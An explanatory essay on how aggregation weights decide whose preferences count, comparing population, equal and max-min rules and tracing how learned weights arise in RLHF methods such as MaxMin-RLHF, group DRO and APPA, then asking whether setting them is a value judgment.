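# When an algorithm sets how much each group's preferences count: value judgments and accountability in learned aggregation weights

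## What are aggregation weights, and who can set them?

An aggregation weight is a number that sets how much one group's preferences count when a procedure combines several groups' preferences into a single decision. Political parties have used them to elect their leaders, statisticians use them to build indices that rank countries, and at least one charity has used them to share out donated food. A person or committee usually picks the weights, but in some newer systems an optimization procedure computes them from data.

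Social choice theory studies such procedures. Its basic object is the social choice function, which Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, defines as a mapping from every voter's ranking of the alternatives to one winner. Groups can take the place of voters. A constituency, or group, is a set of people whose preferences enter a collective decision as one input, such as the residents of a country or the drivers on a delivery platform. Somebody has to draw the boundaries between groups before weighting them, and the arithmetic is simplest when nobody belongs to more than one. The usual weighted sum does not apply without modification when groups overlap, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, their survey of attempts to make language models reflect human disagreement.

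An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the groups' preferences into one decision, and an aggregation weight is a number inside that rule. An optimizer is a program that searches for the best setting of something, and its objective is the quantity it has to make as large or as small as possible. The most common rule multiplies each group's satisfaction with an option by the group's weight and adds up the results:

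score(option) = w₁ × s₁(option) + w₂ × s₂(option) + …

Here w is a group's weight, s is its satisfaction, and the weights add up to 1. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) uses a sum of this form to combine what different stakeholders want from a test of AI systems, and gives population size and institutional priority as examples of what the weights might express. The formula handles both in the same way, even though a census can count population size, while institutional priority is whatever the people in charge of the institution prefer.

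### Three groups and three options

Suppose a public agency must choose one of three options, X, Y or Z, for a population made up of groups A, B and C. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and the highest figure under each rule is in bold.

| Option | A (60% of people) | B (30%) | C (10%) | Average weighted by population | Average with equal weights | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **0.68** | 0.50 | 0.2 |
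| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | **0.567** | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.533 | **0.5** |

If the agency weights each group by its share of the population, X wins with 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68. If each group gets a weight of one third, Y wins with 0.567. The max-min rule chooses the option whose worst-off group does best, so it selects Z, where no group falls below 0.5. The preferences are the same in all three cases. Wu and Bodhwani describe these three rules as expressing different normative priorities, and the table supports them at least in showing that whoever chooses the rule determines which option wins.

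Max-min has no fixed weights. It puts all the weight on whichever group does worst under the option being evaluated, which is C for X and Y, and A and B jointly for Z. Max-min can conflict with a plain sum even when there is no small minority. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, built hundreds of cases in which two people rate five options and the option with the highest total differs from the option with the highest minimum.

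A weight can also change a lot without changing the decision. If C's weight rises from its population value of 0.1 while A and B still share the remainder two to one, X keeps winning until C's weight reaches one third. Y wins between one third and 0.4, and Z wins above 0.4. So the agency could truthfully announce that it had tripled C's weight, from 0.1 to 0.3, and still choose X. It therefore helps to distinguish a group's nominal weight, the number in the formula, from its effective weight, the influence it actually has on the outcome.

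Even when the weights are fixed, the winner can depend on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three candidates and each ballot counts the same. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, elects one candidate. Instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, elects another. Ranked pairs, which compares candidates two at a time and drops the narrowest majority if the majorities form a cycle, elects the third.

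Comparing the groups' scores in the table also assumes that 0.5 means the same thing for A as for C. If the members of C are simply harsh graders, the max-min rule gives them protection they don't need, and we couldn't tell from the nine satisfaction figures.

### By decision, by asking people, or by an optimizer

The British Labour Party chose its weights at party conferences. Until 1981, only its members of parliament (MPs) elected the leader. A special conference that January created an electoral college with sections for the MPs, the constituency parties and the affiliated trade unions. The party leadership wanted half the vote for the unions and a quarter for each of the others, and the national executive wanted equal thirds. The conference adopted a third proposal, which gave the unions 40% and the other two sections 30% each. Another conference changed this to equal thirds in 1993.

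Those thirds decided the result in 2010, when Ed Miliband beat his brother David by about 51% to 49%. YouGov's *How Ed Miliband won* reports that David led by 7% among members of the British and European parliaments and by 9% among party members. Ed's lead of 20% among trade unionists outweighed both. On those margins, David would have won if the union section had counted for less than about 29%, with the other two sections splitting the rest. People complained about the result, but it was clear that the weights came from a conference vote.

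A second way is to ask the people concerned. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Each participant built a small model of their own views on who should get a donation, and the models then voted. All but one of the participants said that the groups' models should not count equally. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors put themselves last or tied for last, because their involvement ends once the food leaves their doors. Three staff members took part, so the researchers counted each one's vote 46/3 times, or about 15, out of a total of 100.

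Asking people what the weights should be moves the decision, but somebody still has to choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Lee and colleagues did not ask the clients who eat the food, because the nonprofit had no contact details for them, clients generally knew little about how the food reached them, and the staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. The researchers averaged the answers they collected, which is itself an aggregation rule with equal weights.

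The third way is to have an optimizer compute the weights from data instead of having a person fix them. Weights set this way are learned weights. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) train one language model to suit several groups. At every training step, they recompute each group's weight from how well the model has matched that group's preferences so far, and they give more weight to groups it has matched less well. They contrast this with an earlier method in which a researcher sets a single number by hand before training, applies it to everyone and never updates it.

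People who build composite indicators, which combine many statistics into one score, face similar choices to those in machine learning. *Weighting methods*, a set of slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists equal weights, weights from statistical methods such as regression, and weights from public or expert opinion. An agency that defaults to equal weights still favours somebody, since moving from population weights to equal ones in the three-group example switches the decision from X to Y.

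### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With language models, groups can also receive weights that nobody set. This usually happens through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) described RLHF as the main method by which leading AI companies made their models more capable and controllable. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), divides it into three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. Next they show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a second model that scores each output. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely it is that people prefer the higher-scoring output. Finally, the engineers train the language model to produce outputs that score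 well, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. None of these steps mentions groups, but if A supplies 60% of the comparisons, B 30% and C 10%, a single reward model learns a blend of their preferences in roughly those proportions. Each group then has an implicit weight, which is the weight it in fact receives although nobody wrote one down. Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model for each group and applying the max-min rule across them, which *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls the de facto framework for fairness between groups.

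### Transparency, auditability, contestability, accountability

Suppose the agency has chosen X, and group C, whose satisfaction is 0.2, objects. C's options depend on four properties of the arrangement that people often confuse with one another.

Transparency means the agency discloses its rule and its weights. It could post the figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on its website while keeping the satisfaction scores and the software private and offering no appeal. C would know the official weights but could not verify that the software uses them, and no official would have to answer C.

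A system is auditable if outsiders can check what it does against what its operator says about it. An agency can allow this without disclosing any weights. Suppose it declares only that it treats the three groups equally, but lets researchers enter satisfaction scores and see which option the system selects. They enter the scores from the table above, for which equal weights would select Y. The system selects X, so the declaration is false. The researchers still don't know the weights, because with A and B weighted in proportion to their populations, the system would select X whether C's weight was 0.05 or 0.3. Du tested three language models this way, using cases on which the two rules disagree and comparing the models' recommendations with what each rule would select. Du notes that a match does not show that the model followed the rule internally. Even a finding that an operator's declaration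 is false does not oblige anyone to act.

C might do better with contestability, the ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. An appeals desk could replace X with Z whenever enough members of C complain, yet give no reasons, keep the weights secret and admit no researchers. C would get what it wanted this time, but the weights would stay the same, so the next decision would probably go the same way as the first.

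Accountability means that someone must explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. For example, the agency's director might have to defend the choice of X before a closed committee that can dismiss her if her reasons are bad. She would be accountable to the committee even though the public never sees the weights, no outsider can test the system, and C cannot reopen the decision.

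It is hardest to say who set the weights when they are learned. Suppose the committee asks the director why C counts for only a tenth. If she chose population weights, she can reply that every person should count once, and the committee can accept or reject that argument. If a training procedure produced the number, she can truthfully say that she never chose it, and that the program computed it from the data and may compute a different one next week. The engineer who built the program can say that he chose an objective but no weights. The people whose preferences went into the data decided only which options they liked. The Stanford chapter calls the choice of an aggregation method a value judgment, though not everyone need extend that view to a number a machine has computed. Someone ordinarily makes a judgment, and it is unclear whether anyone decided weights that an optimizer produced.

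## How does an optimizer arrive at the weights?

Some objectives determine how much each group counts even when an engineer specifies no weights. The max-min rule is the clearest example. It maximizes the outcome of the worst-off group, but solving it exactly also produces a number for every group, and these numbers serve as the weights in a weighted sum.

### The weights inside the max-min rule

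Return to the agency with three groups and three options, and let it use a lottery that picks X with probability x, Y with probability y and Z with probability z. A group's satisfaction with the lottery is its average satisfaction over many draws. This makes sense for decisions that recur, and a language model already works this way, since it draws each answer at random from the answers it could give. If t stands for the satisfaction of the worst-off group, the agency has to make t as large as possible while keeping

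0.9x + 0.6y + 0.5z ≥ t (group A)

0.4x + 0.7y + 0.5z ≥ t (group B)

0.2x + 0.4y + 0.6z ≥ t (group C)

with x, y and z adding up to 1 and none of them negative. Mathematicians call this a linear program, and it is small enough to solve by hand. The best lottery gives X a chance of 1/23, Y 5/23 and Z 17/23. Every group then averages 0.539, whereas choosing Z every time leaves A and B at 0.5.

The textbook way to solve such a problem attaches a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each group's constraint. With multipliers a, b and c, the constraints move into the objective:

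t + a × (A's satisfaction − t) + b × (B's satisfaction − t) + c × (C's satisfaction − t)

At the optimum a small change in t must make no difference, so the terms in t have to cancel, which happens only if a + b + c = 1. That leaves a times A's satisfaction plus b times B's plus c times C's, an ordinary weighted sum. The multipliers are aggregation weights. The right values are those that make the best available weighted score as low as possible, and in this example that means all three options tie:

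0.9a + 0.4b + 0.2c = 0.6a + 0.7b + 0.4c = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.6c

The solution is 10/23 for A, 4/23 for B and 9/23 for C, and each side then equals 0.539.

A multiplier also measures how much the lowest satisfaction level would rise if one group received a little extra satisfaction regardless of the lottery's outcome. If C received an extra 0.01, the agency could rearrange the lottery so that everyone ended up 0.0039 higher. The same addition for B would raise the lowest level by only 0.0017. B's weight is low because helping B does little for whoever is worst off.

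B makes up 30% of the population but gets 17% of the weight, a figure nobody chose. The population shares appear nowhere in the equations, so B would get 4/23 whether it was 3% of the population or 90%. The list of options, however, can change the weights a great deal. Suppose the agency drops Y, which the lottery picked only about one time in five. Its best choice is then Z every time. C gets 0.6, which is above the floor of 0.5, and a group above the floor has a multiplier of zero. B's weight jumps to at least 80% and A gets the rest, even though no group's preferences have changed.

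The weights also do not describe the decision completely. With weights of 10/23, 4/23 and 9/23, all three options tie, so an official who knew only the weights could not work out that Z should come up 17 times in 23.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) applies the same exchange of a minimum for a weighted sum to language models. It trains a separate model for each objective and blends the models using weights computed by an optimizer. Wang and colleagues prove that the max-min objective equals a weighted sum whose weights make its best achievable value as small as possible. In their first experiment, some of the data favoured positive film reviews and the rest favoured short ones, and the weight on positivity settled at 0.386. The second experiment aimed for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. The weight on humour fell to about zero because the model trained for harmlessness already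 did well enough on humour. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for straying from the starting model, the three weights moved closer together. These weights apply to qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same, and the penalty changed the weights even though it had nothing to do with whose preferences matter.

Setting the weights by hand doesn't always avoid this. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on pluralistic alignment with limited feedback, has a theorem about objectives with an adjustable aversion to inequality. For any set of positive weights, once the aversion is high enough, the weighted objective selects the same max-min allocation as the unweighted one, so the weights no longer affect the result.

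Other objectives, such as the product of the groups' satisfaction, imply other weights. Economists call this product Nash welfare, and *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places it between the plain sum and the max-min rule. Raising a group from 0.2 to 0.21 increases the product by 5%, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.81 increases it by 1.25%. In general, each group's gains count in proportion to 1 divided by its current satisfaction, and a derivative in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has this form. Multiplying all of one group's scores by a constant also leaves the choice unchanged, which *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives as an advantage of the product. The agency maximizes the product by picking Y about 86% of the time and Z the rest.

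| Group | Population share | Max-min weight | Max-min weight without Y | Weight implied by the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 43% | 0–20% | 31% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 80–100% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 39% | 0% | 42% |

### Raising the weight of whichever group is behind

A large model has too many possible answers to write out the linear program, so researchers approach the solution in small steps. They built on group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which is designed to minimize the largest group loss, where loss measures how badly a model does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the loop. In each iteration, the algorithm takes an example from one of the groups and multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the product of the loss and a step size. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and adjusts the model by an amount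 proportional to the group's weight.

The agency could run a version of this itself. Suppose a group's loss is 1 minus its satisfaction, the weights start equal, the step size is 1, and all three groups' weights are updated at once. Y wins the first round. C did worst under Y, so its weight rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Y wins again and C's weight rises to 0.45, so Z wins the third round. C is now the best-served group, and its weight falls until Y wins again. The weights never settle, but with small steps their average over many rounds approaches 10/23, 4/23 and 9/23, and the share of rounds each option wins approaches its probability in the lottery.

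Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the method practical for large neural networks. Their groups were mostly not constituencies, but their results are still relevant to how learned weights behave. One group was photographs of waterbirds on land, which made up 56 of the 4,795 training images. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy in the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with fixed weights that compensated for group size, and 77.7% with learned weights. Small groups are not always the hardest for a model to classify, so a formula based on size can emphasize the wrong groups.

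The learned weights made a difference only when a separate setting kept the network from memorizing all its training data. On photographs of celebrities, where the smallest group was blond men, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. The networks had memorized the training photographs, so every group's training loss was close to zero and changing the groups' weights had little effect. Sagawa and colleagues then made a standard penalty on the network's parameters a thousand times stronger, so that it could no longer memorize everything. With this change, group DRO reached 86.7% in the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training.

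They also show that there may be no fixed weights to find. In convex problems, which include the agency's once it can use lotteries, the max-min solution is always among the best choices under some set of fixed weights. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a max-min network may not match any fixed weights. Suppose option P gives group A a score of 1 and group B a score of 0, Q does the reverse, and R gives both 0.4. Without lotteries, max-min selects R, but no weighted sum does, because one group must have at least half the weight and that group's favourite option then scores at least 0.5, compared with 0.4 for R.

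Chakraborty and colleagues brought the idea to RLHF in 2024. At each step, their algorithm identifies the group that the current model serves worst and trains on that group's reward model alone. One group therefore has all the weight at any moment, and a group's weight over a whole run is roughly the share of steps at which it was served worst. The researchers set the number of groups beforehand, and the algorithm finds the groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refitting the reward models, and repeating until the assignments settle. In the larger experiments, the language model GPT-4 simulated the raters. In one test, where one group was ten times the size of the other, a model trained on a single reward beat the starting model in 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. The max-min model won 60%, and it also did slightly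 better for the majority.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained without reward models and used the gradual update, so a group's weight grows with its accumulated losses. They describe training as a zero-sum game in which one player adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to increase it. They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The weights rose for two countries and fell for three, and the worst-off country's results improved.

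The two countries that gained weight were those whose answers the model had predicted worst before this stage of training began, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model. So a country can gain weight because a company's earlier training data covered it badly, and lose weight because its opinions are easy to predict. Neither reason has much to do with how strong the country's claim is. The researchers concede that max-min may be too conservative and offer a parameter that trades off the worst case against the average, but they leave open how to set it for a given application.

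### One step of APPA

APPA, the method that Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki published in April 2026, keeps some weight on every group instead of jumping to the one in last place. It is a form of federated learning, in which each group's data stay with the group and a central server sees only scores. At each training step the server's model answers a batch of survey questions and sends the answers out. Each group returns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well an answer matches its own views, and the server updates a running history for the group:

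new history = 0.8 × old history + 0.2 × latest average reward

The histories start at zero. The server turns them into weights with a reversed softmax, a formula that gives larger weights to groups with lower histories:

weight = exp((1 − history) / 0.1), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all groups

The 0.1 is the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the groups furthest behind, and a higher one spreads it out. The server then combines the groups' rewards for each answer into one number:

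combined reward = log(average over groups of exp(weight × reward))

The model learns from this number as it would from the score of a single reward model. Before combining the groups' rewards, the server computes a fairness index, which equals 1 when all groups give the same reward and falls as their rewards spread out. For each question, the index is 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The server averages the index over the batch. If that average is 0.99 or more, the server skips the weights and takes a plain average of the rewards.

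Suppose three groups have histories of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their current rewards equal their histories. The fairness index is 0.987, just below the threshold, so the weights apply.

| History | Weight at temperature 0.1 | Weight at temperature 0.5 | Share of influence at temperature 0.1 | Share if the index were above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 7% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 21% | 33% |
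| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 72% | 33% |

A group's share of influence differs from its weight because the model responds to how much the combined reward changes when that group's reward changes. This derivative is proportional to weight × exp(weight × reward), so the weight appears twice in the formula. At temperature 0.1, the group furthest behind has a weight of 0.67 and 72% of the influence.

The derivative also depends on the reward, but in the wrong direction. If the lagging group gives an answer a reward of 0 instead of 0.6, its share for that answer drops from 72% to 63%, so it loses influence on the question where the model serves it worst. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that larger weights usually bring more influence but don't guarantee it for every batch.

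The threshold has a bigger effect. If the three rewards were 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, the index would be 0.997 and each group would get exactly a third of the weight, whatever its history. When the gap narrows modestly, the lagging group loses more than half its influence in a single step.

### How well it worked

Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on two sets of opinion surveys, one with countries as the groups and the other with parts of the US population. They used three small models, with 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters. Each model had to predict what share of a group would choose each answer to a multiple-choice question, or rank the answers by popularity. They compared APPA with a plain average and with a min rule, which uses only the lowest of the groups' rewards.

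The largest reported improvement over averaging for the worst-off group was 28%, when Google's Gemma-2-2B ranked answers for countries. The lowest country score rose from 0.359 with averaging to 0.461. The same model had scored 0.434 before any of this training, so most of the improvement recovers performance lost in the other stages of training. In predicting how a country's answers divide, the gains over averaging were about 4% for the two larger models and 15% for the smallest.

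On the country surveys, APPA also beat the min rule for the worst-off country in every configuration, even though the min rule is designed only to help the worst-off. Part of the explanation may be that the min rule and the reported score calculate the minimum differently. The min rule, as the researchers had defined it a few months earlier, takes the lowest group reward on each question, whereas the reported score averages each group's rewards over all questions and then takes the lowest average. The min rule also discards most of the feedback at every step.

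Results on the US surveys were more mixed. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the min rule predicted how answers divide better than APPA did, with an average score of 0.823 against 0.780. The researchers attributed this to the model's limited capacity. The min rule also had slightly higher worst-group scores in ranking for two of the three models, 0.294 against 0.285 and 0.237 against 0.230. The tables give one figure per configuration without error bars, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small are real or noise.

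Survey data was missing for many countries on some questions, so the researchers trained a separate model, PluralLLM, to predict how each group's answers would divide on every question. They used its predictions both as rewards in training and to score the results, and no Nigerian or American judged any of the language model's answers. A higher score for Nigeria therefore means that the language model has moved closer to PluralLLM's estimate of Nigerian opinion. If that estimate is poor, APPA may give Nigeria more weight and train the model toward opinions that Nigerians don't hold.

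An earlier version of the method shows how much one setting can matter. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, used one model, one dataset and nearly the same formulas, but with a fairness threshold of 0.9, which is easy to reach. Before the training with group rewards began, their model already had a fairness index of 0.98 on one measure of agreement and 0.97 on another. With those two measures as rewards, the adaptive weights would have had little chance to switch on, and the results are consistent with this. On a rank correlation for the worst-off group, the adaptive rule and the plain average both scored 0.21 with the first reward, while the min rule scored 0.34. With the second reward, the adaptive rule and the plain average both scored 0.19. In these cases the adaptive rule was probably just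 averaging, although the paper credits it with consistently superior fairness.

With other rewards, the two rules did produce different results. In one ranking test, the fairness index was 0.95 under the adaptive rule and 0.92 under the plain average, but the worst-off group scored lower under the adaptive rule, at 0.45 rather than 0.47. For the April version, the researchers chose 0.99 so that the adaptive weights would stay active for most of the training. When the task was to predict how countries' answers divide, the index still finished above 0.999, so every country had an equal weight again by the end. The April paper reports how well the models matched the groups but not the weights the groups received during training.

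### What people chose

Nobody typed in a weight for Nigeria or for American Southerners. The researchers did choose the objective, and they made at least five further choices that shape the weights it produces:

- They chose the groups. The US groups include Protestants, conservatives, men, Southerners and white people, so one man can belong to all five. Dividing a group also changes its weight. If someone split the lagging group in the worked step into two halves with identical views, the halves would have a combined weight of 80%, up from 67%. Under an exact max-min rule, the halves would simply share the original weight.

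- They chose the reward metric, which determines who counts as lagging. Suppose a question has four answers running from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the model predicts that everyone strongly agrees. In one group 30% chose the next answer along, and in another 20% chose the opposite extreme. The metric used for the country surveys, Jensen–Shannon divergence, ignores the order of the answers and gives the groups 0.83 and 0.89, so the first is behind. The one used for the US surveys, Wasserstein distance, charges for how far apart the answers are and gives 0.90 and 0.80, so the second is behind. With those scores as histories, the second group's weight would be 35% under one metric and 73% under the other.

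- They set the temperature at 0.1 for every experiment and left a fuller search of the settings to future work. Close to zero, the temperature would put all the weight on the group in last place, and a very high one would make the weights equal.

- They set the smoothing at 0.8, which controls how long a group's past counts. If the lagging group's reward jumped from 0.6 to 0.8, its history would rise only to 0.64 and it would keep 57% of the weight at the next step. With no smoothing it would drop to 21% at once.

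- They set the fairness threshold at 0.9 in December 2025 and at 0.99 four months later. For the three groups in the worked step, that change alone takes the lagging group from a third of the influence to 72%.

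## Is setting the weights a value judgment or a technical matter?

A question is technical if it has a correct answer once someone has fixed the goal. An engineer who knows what load a bridge must carry can calculate how thick its beams should be. A question calls for a value judgment if people who agree on every fact and reason without mistakes can still disagree about the answer. By this test, choosing the max-min rule over a plain sum looks like a value judgment, while calculating the weight of 4/23 that the rule gives group B looks technical. The dispute is about whether a value judgment about the objective also counts as a judgment about the resulting weights.

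### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi tried to derive the aggregation rule from a few axioms. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes, and that society does the same. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. These assumptions imply that society's score for any option is a weighted sum of the individual scores. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but others later proved the theorem in several different ways.

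Suppose the agency with three groups considers a fourth option, W, which gives each group what it would get on average from a coin flip between X and Z: 0.7 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.4 for C. Every group is indifferent between W and the coin flip, so the agency must be too, and its score for W must be halfway between its scores for X and Z. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture. The agency's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the groups' scores, apart from a constant that affects no decision.

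The axioms do not determine the weights. For three groups, weights of one third each satisfy them, and so do 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Pareto indifference even permits negative weights, which theorists exclude with a stronger condition. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a later version of the theorem guarantees non-negative weights but could not guarantee equal ones without giving a meaning to the scale on which people's utilities are measured.

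The theorem also offers little support for weights that change. Harsanyi's weights are the same in every situation, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out, whereas APPA recomputes its weights at every training step. The max-min rule violates the axioms. Its best lottery gives the worst-off group 0.539, more than any single option does, so the agency prefers the lottery to every option in it. Nobody who ranks lotteries by expected utility can have that preference. This may count against the axioms instead of the rule. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people need one indivisible good, tossing a coin for it can be fairer than giving it to either of them.

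### A common scale

Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes this line against Harsanyi. The three-group example shows how much depends on such comparisons. Suppose the agency decides that C's members are harsh graders and multiplies their scores by 1.25, so that C's scores for X, Y and Z become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The agency then solves the max-min problem again.

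| | C's scores as given | C's scores × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of X | 4% | 9% |
| Chance of Y | 22% | 47% |
| Chance of Z | 74% | 43% |
| Weight of A | 43% | 47% |
| Weight of B | 17% | 19% |
| Weight of C | 39% | 34% |

The lottery used to pick C's favourite option, Z, three times in four and now picks it less than half the time. C's average satisfaction, measured on its original scale, falls from 0.539 to 0.468. C's weight fell by exactly enough to cancel the larger scores, so in the old units the three weights are still in the ratio 10 to 4 to 9. The lottery changed because C no longer looks so badly off under X and Y, and an auditor who checked only the weights would miss most of this.

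In a fixed weighted sum, multiplying C's scores by 1.25 has the same effect as multiplying C's weight by 1.25. This is why *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes interpersonal comparisons as entering Harsanyi's result through the weights. If the agency starts from equal weights, Y wins until the correction to C's scores reaches 1.5, and Z wins above that.

One possible fix is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Engineers might do this as routine data cleaning. In the example, the worst-off group under Y then scores 0.25, while X and Z each leave some group at 0, so an agency that uses the max-min rule to pick a single option switches from Z to Y.

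Economists have looked for a better-justified scale. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable when a common unit measures all of them, much as a price in pounds can measure very different goods. Suppose £10 raises group A's satisfaction by 0.01 and group C's by 0.05, because C is poorer. In pounds, a 0.1 gain in satisfaction is worth £100 to A and only £20 to C, so C's gains count for a fifth as much. If an hour off the waiting time pleases both groups equally, measuring in hours makes their gains count the same.

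Caradonna and Raines narrow the choice. When people rank lotteries by expected utility and their preferences vary enough, every admissible unit leads to Harsanyi's sum, to a sum in which each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, to the product of utilities, or to a combination of these. But different units generally produce different social rankings, and choosing among them takes "additional economic or normative considerations". In one of their examples, two tax reforms raise the same revenue, and a planner's ranking of them depends on whether the planner adds up comparable utilities or money-based ones.

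Other theorists use axioms to derive the weights. *Quantifying Inefficiency* derives unique weights from people's preferences over lotteries alone, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding axioms to Harsanyi's. This is progress, because an axiom is easier to debate than a bare number. But someone who rejects the resulting weights can reject an axiom without making a factual or logical error, so choosing the axioms is still a value judgment.

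### Getting an "ought" from data

An engineer might reply that data can determine the weights even if axioms cannot. Economists have argued about this for decades while building indices of well-being, where the weights apply to parts of a person's life, such as income and health, instead of groups of people. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) sorts the methods for setting weights into three classes. Data-driven weights depend only on how people are doing. For example, one method weights each hardship by the share of the population that escapes it, so lacking a refrigerator counts for more as refrigerators spread. Normative weights depend only on someone's view of what matters. Hybrid weights combine the two, through methods such as asking the public which goods are necessities or estimating how strongly health and income predict people's reported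 life satisfaction.

If people's circumstances change while everyone's values stay the same, data-driven weights will change and normative ones will not. By this test, most learned weights are data-driven. In APPA, for example, a country gains weight when the model fits its answers badly, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much the country should count. The Labour Party's 40% weight for the unions was normative. Food Rescue's 46% for its staff, which came from asking the people involved, is closer to a hybrid.

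Decancq and Lugo base their objection to data-driven weights on David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. They cite the economist Andrea Brandolini, who urged caution about "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task". Normative weights avoid this problem, but people disagree about the good life, so any single set of weights imposes some people's values on others.

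Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment. The United Nations' Human Development Index gave equal weight to income, health and education. Decancq and Lugo calculated that, under the index as it then stood, an extra year of life expectancy was worth nearly $7,000 of income per head in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. Probably no one would have defended those figures in advance. On the other hand, when two researchers asked development experts around the world to weight the parts of the index, the average weights did not differ significantly from equal ones.

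The choice of weights can largely determine a ranking. Decancq and Lugo describe a 1987 study of 329 American metropolitan areas in which 134 areas could each rank first, and 150 could each rank last, depending on the weights. Fifty-nine areas could rank either first or last with the same data.

Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme (2025), in *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes*, make a careful case that setting the weights is a technical matter. They complain that researchers who use data-driven weights rarely say what a good method should do. They list six properties it should have, including that it can detect the direction of causation and that its results convert easily into weights. With help from two chatbots, they drew up a long list of statistical models and concluded that only Bayesian networks, which map how variables influence one another, have all six. On European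 survey data, this method put nearly all the weight on health and material deprivation, because these affect life satisfaction both directly and through other parts of life. In the resulting country ranking, Malta rose sharply, and Latvia and Lithuania fell.

Stating the properties first is clearly better than picking whichever method is to hand. But the researchers chose the six properties, and they also chose to treat life satisfaction as the target. Ceriani and colleagues themselves conclude that the choice of method is not neutral. Hume's argument means that a data-driven weight needs at least one premise that the data cannot supply, such as "a part of life should count in proportion to its effect on life satisfaction". Once somebody states that premise, researchers can calculate the weights from the data.

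### Decisions that designers cannot hand over

Value judgments in AI systems can be hard to see because designers often say that they are only following what people want. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate view from which machines could take their ethics. Designers first have to decide whose views count at all (standing), how to measure those views, and how to aggregate them.

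Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving style can change energy use per mile by 13%, so people outside the car have a stake in it, but a car that learns only from its occupants gives them no standing. The designers cannot avoid deciding who has standing by leaving it to the machine. People can vote on who may vote, but someone has to decide who takes part in that first ballot. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum suspects that learning from society appeals to designers partly because it seems to let them abstain from ethics, which he argues they cannot do.

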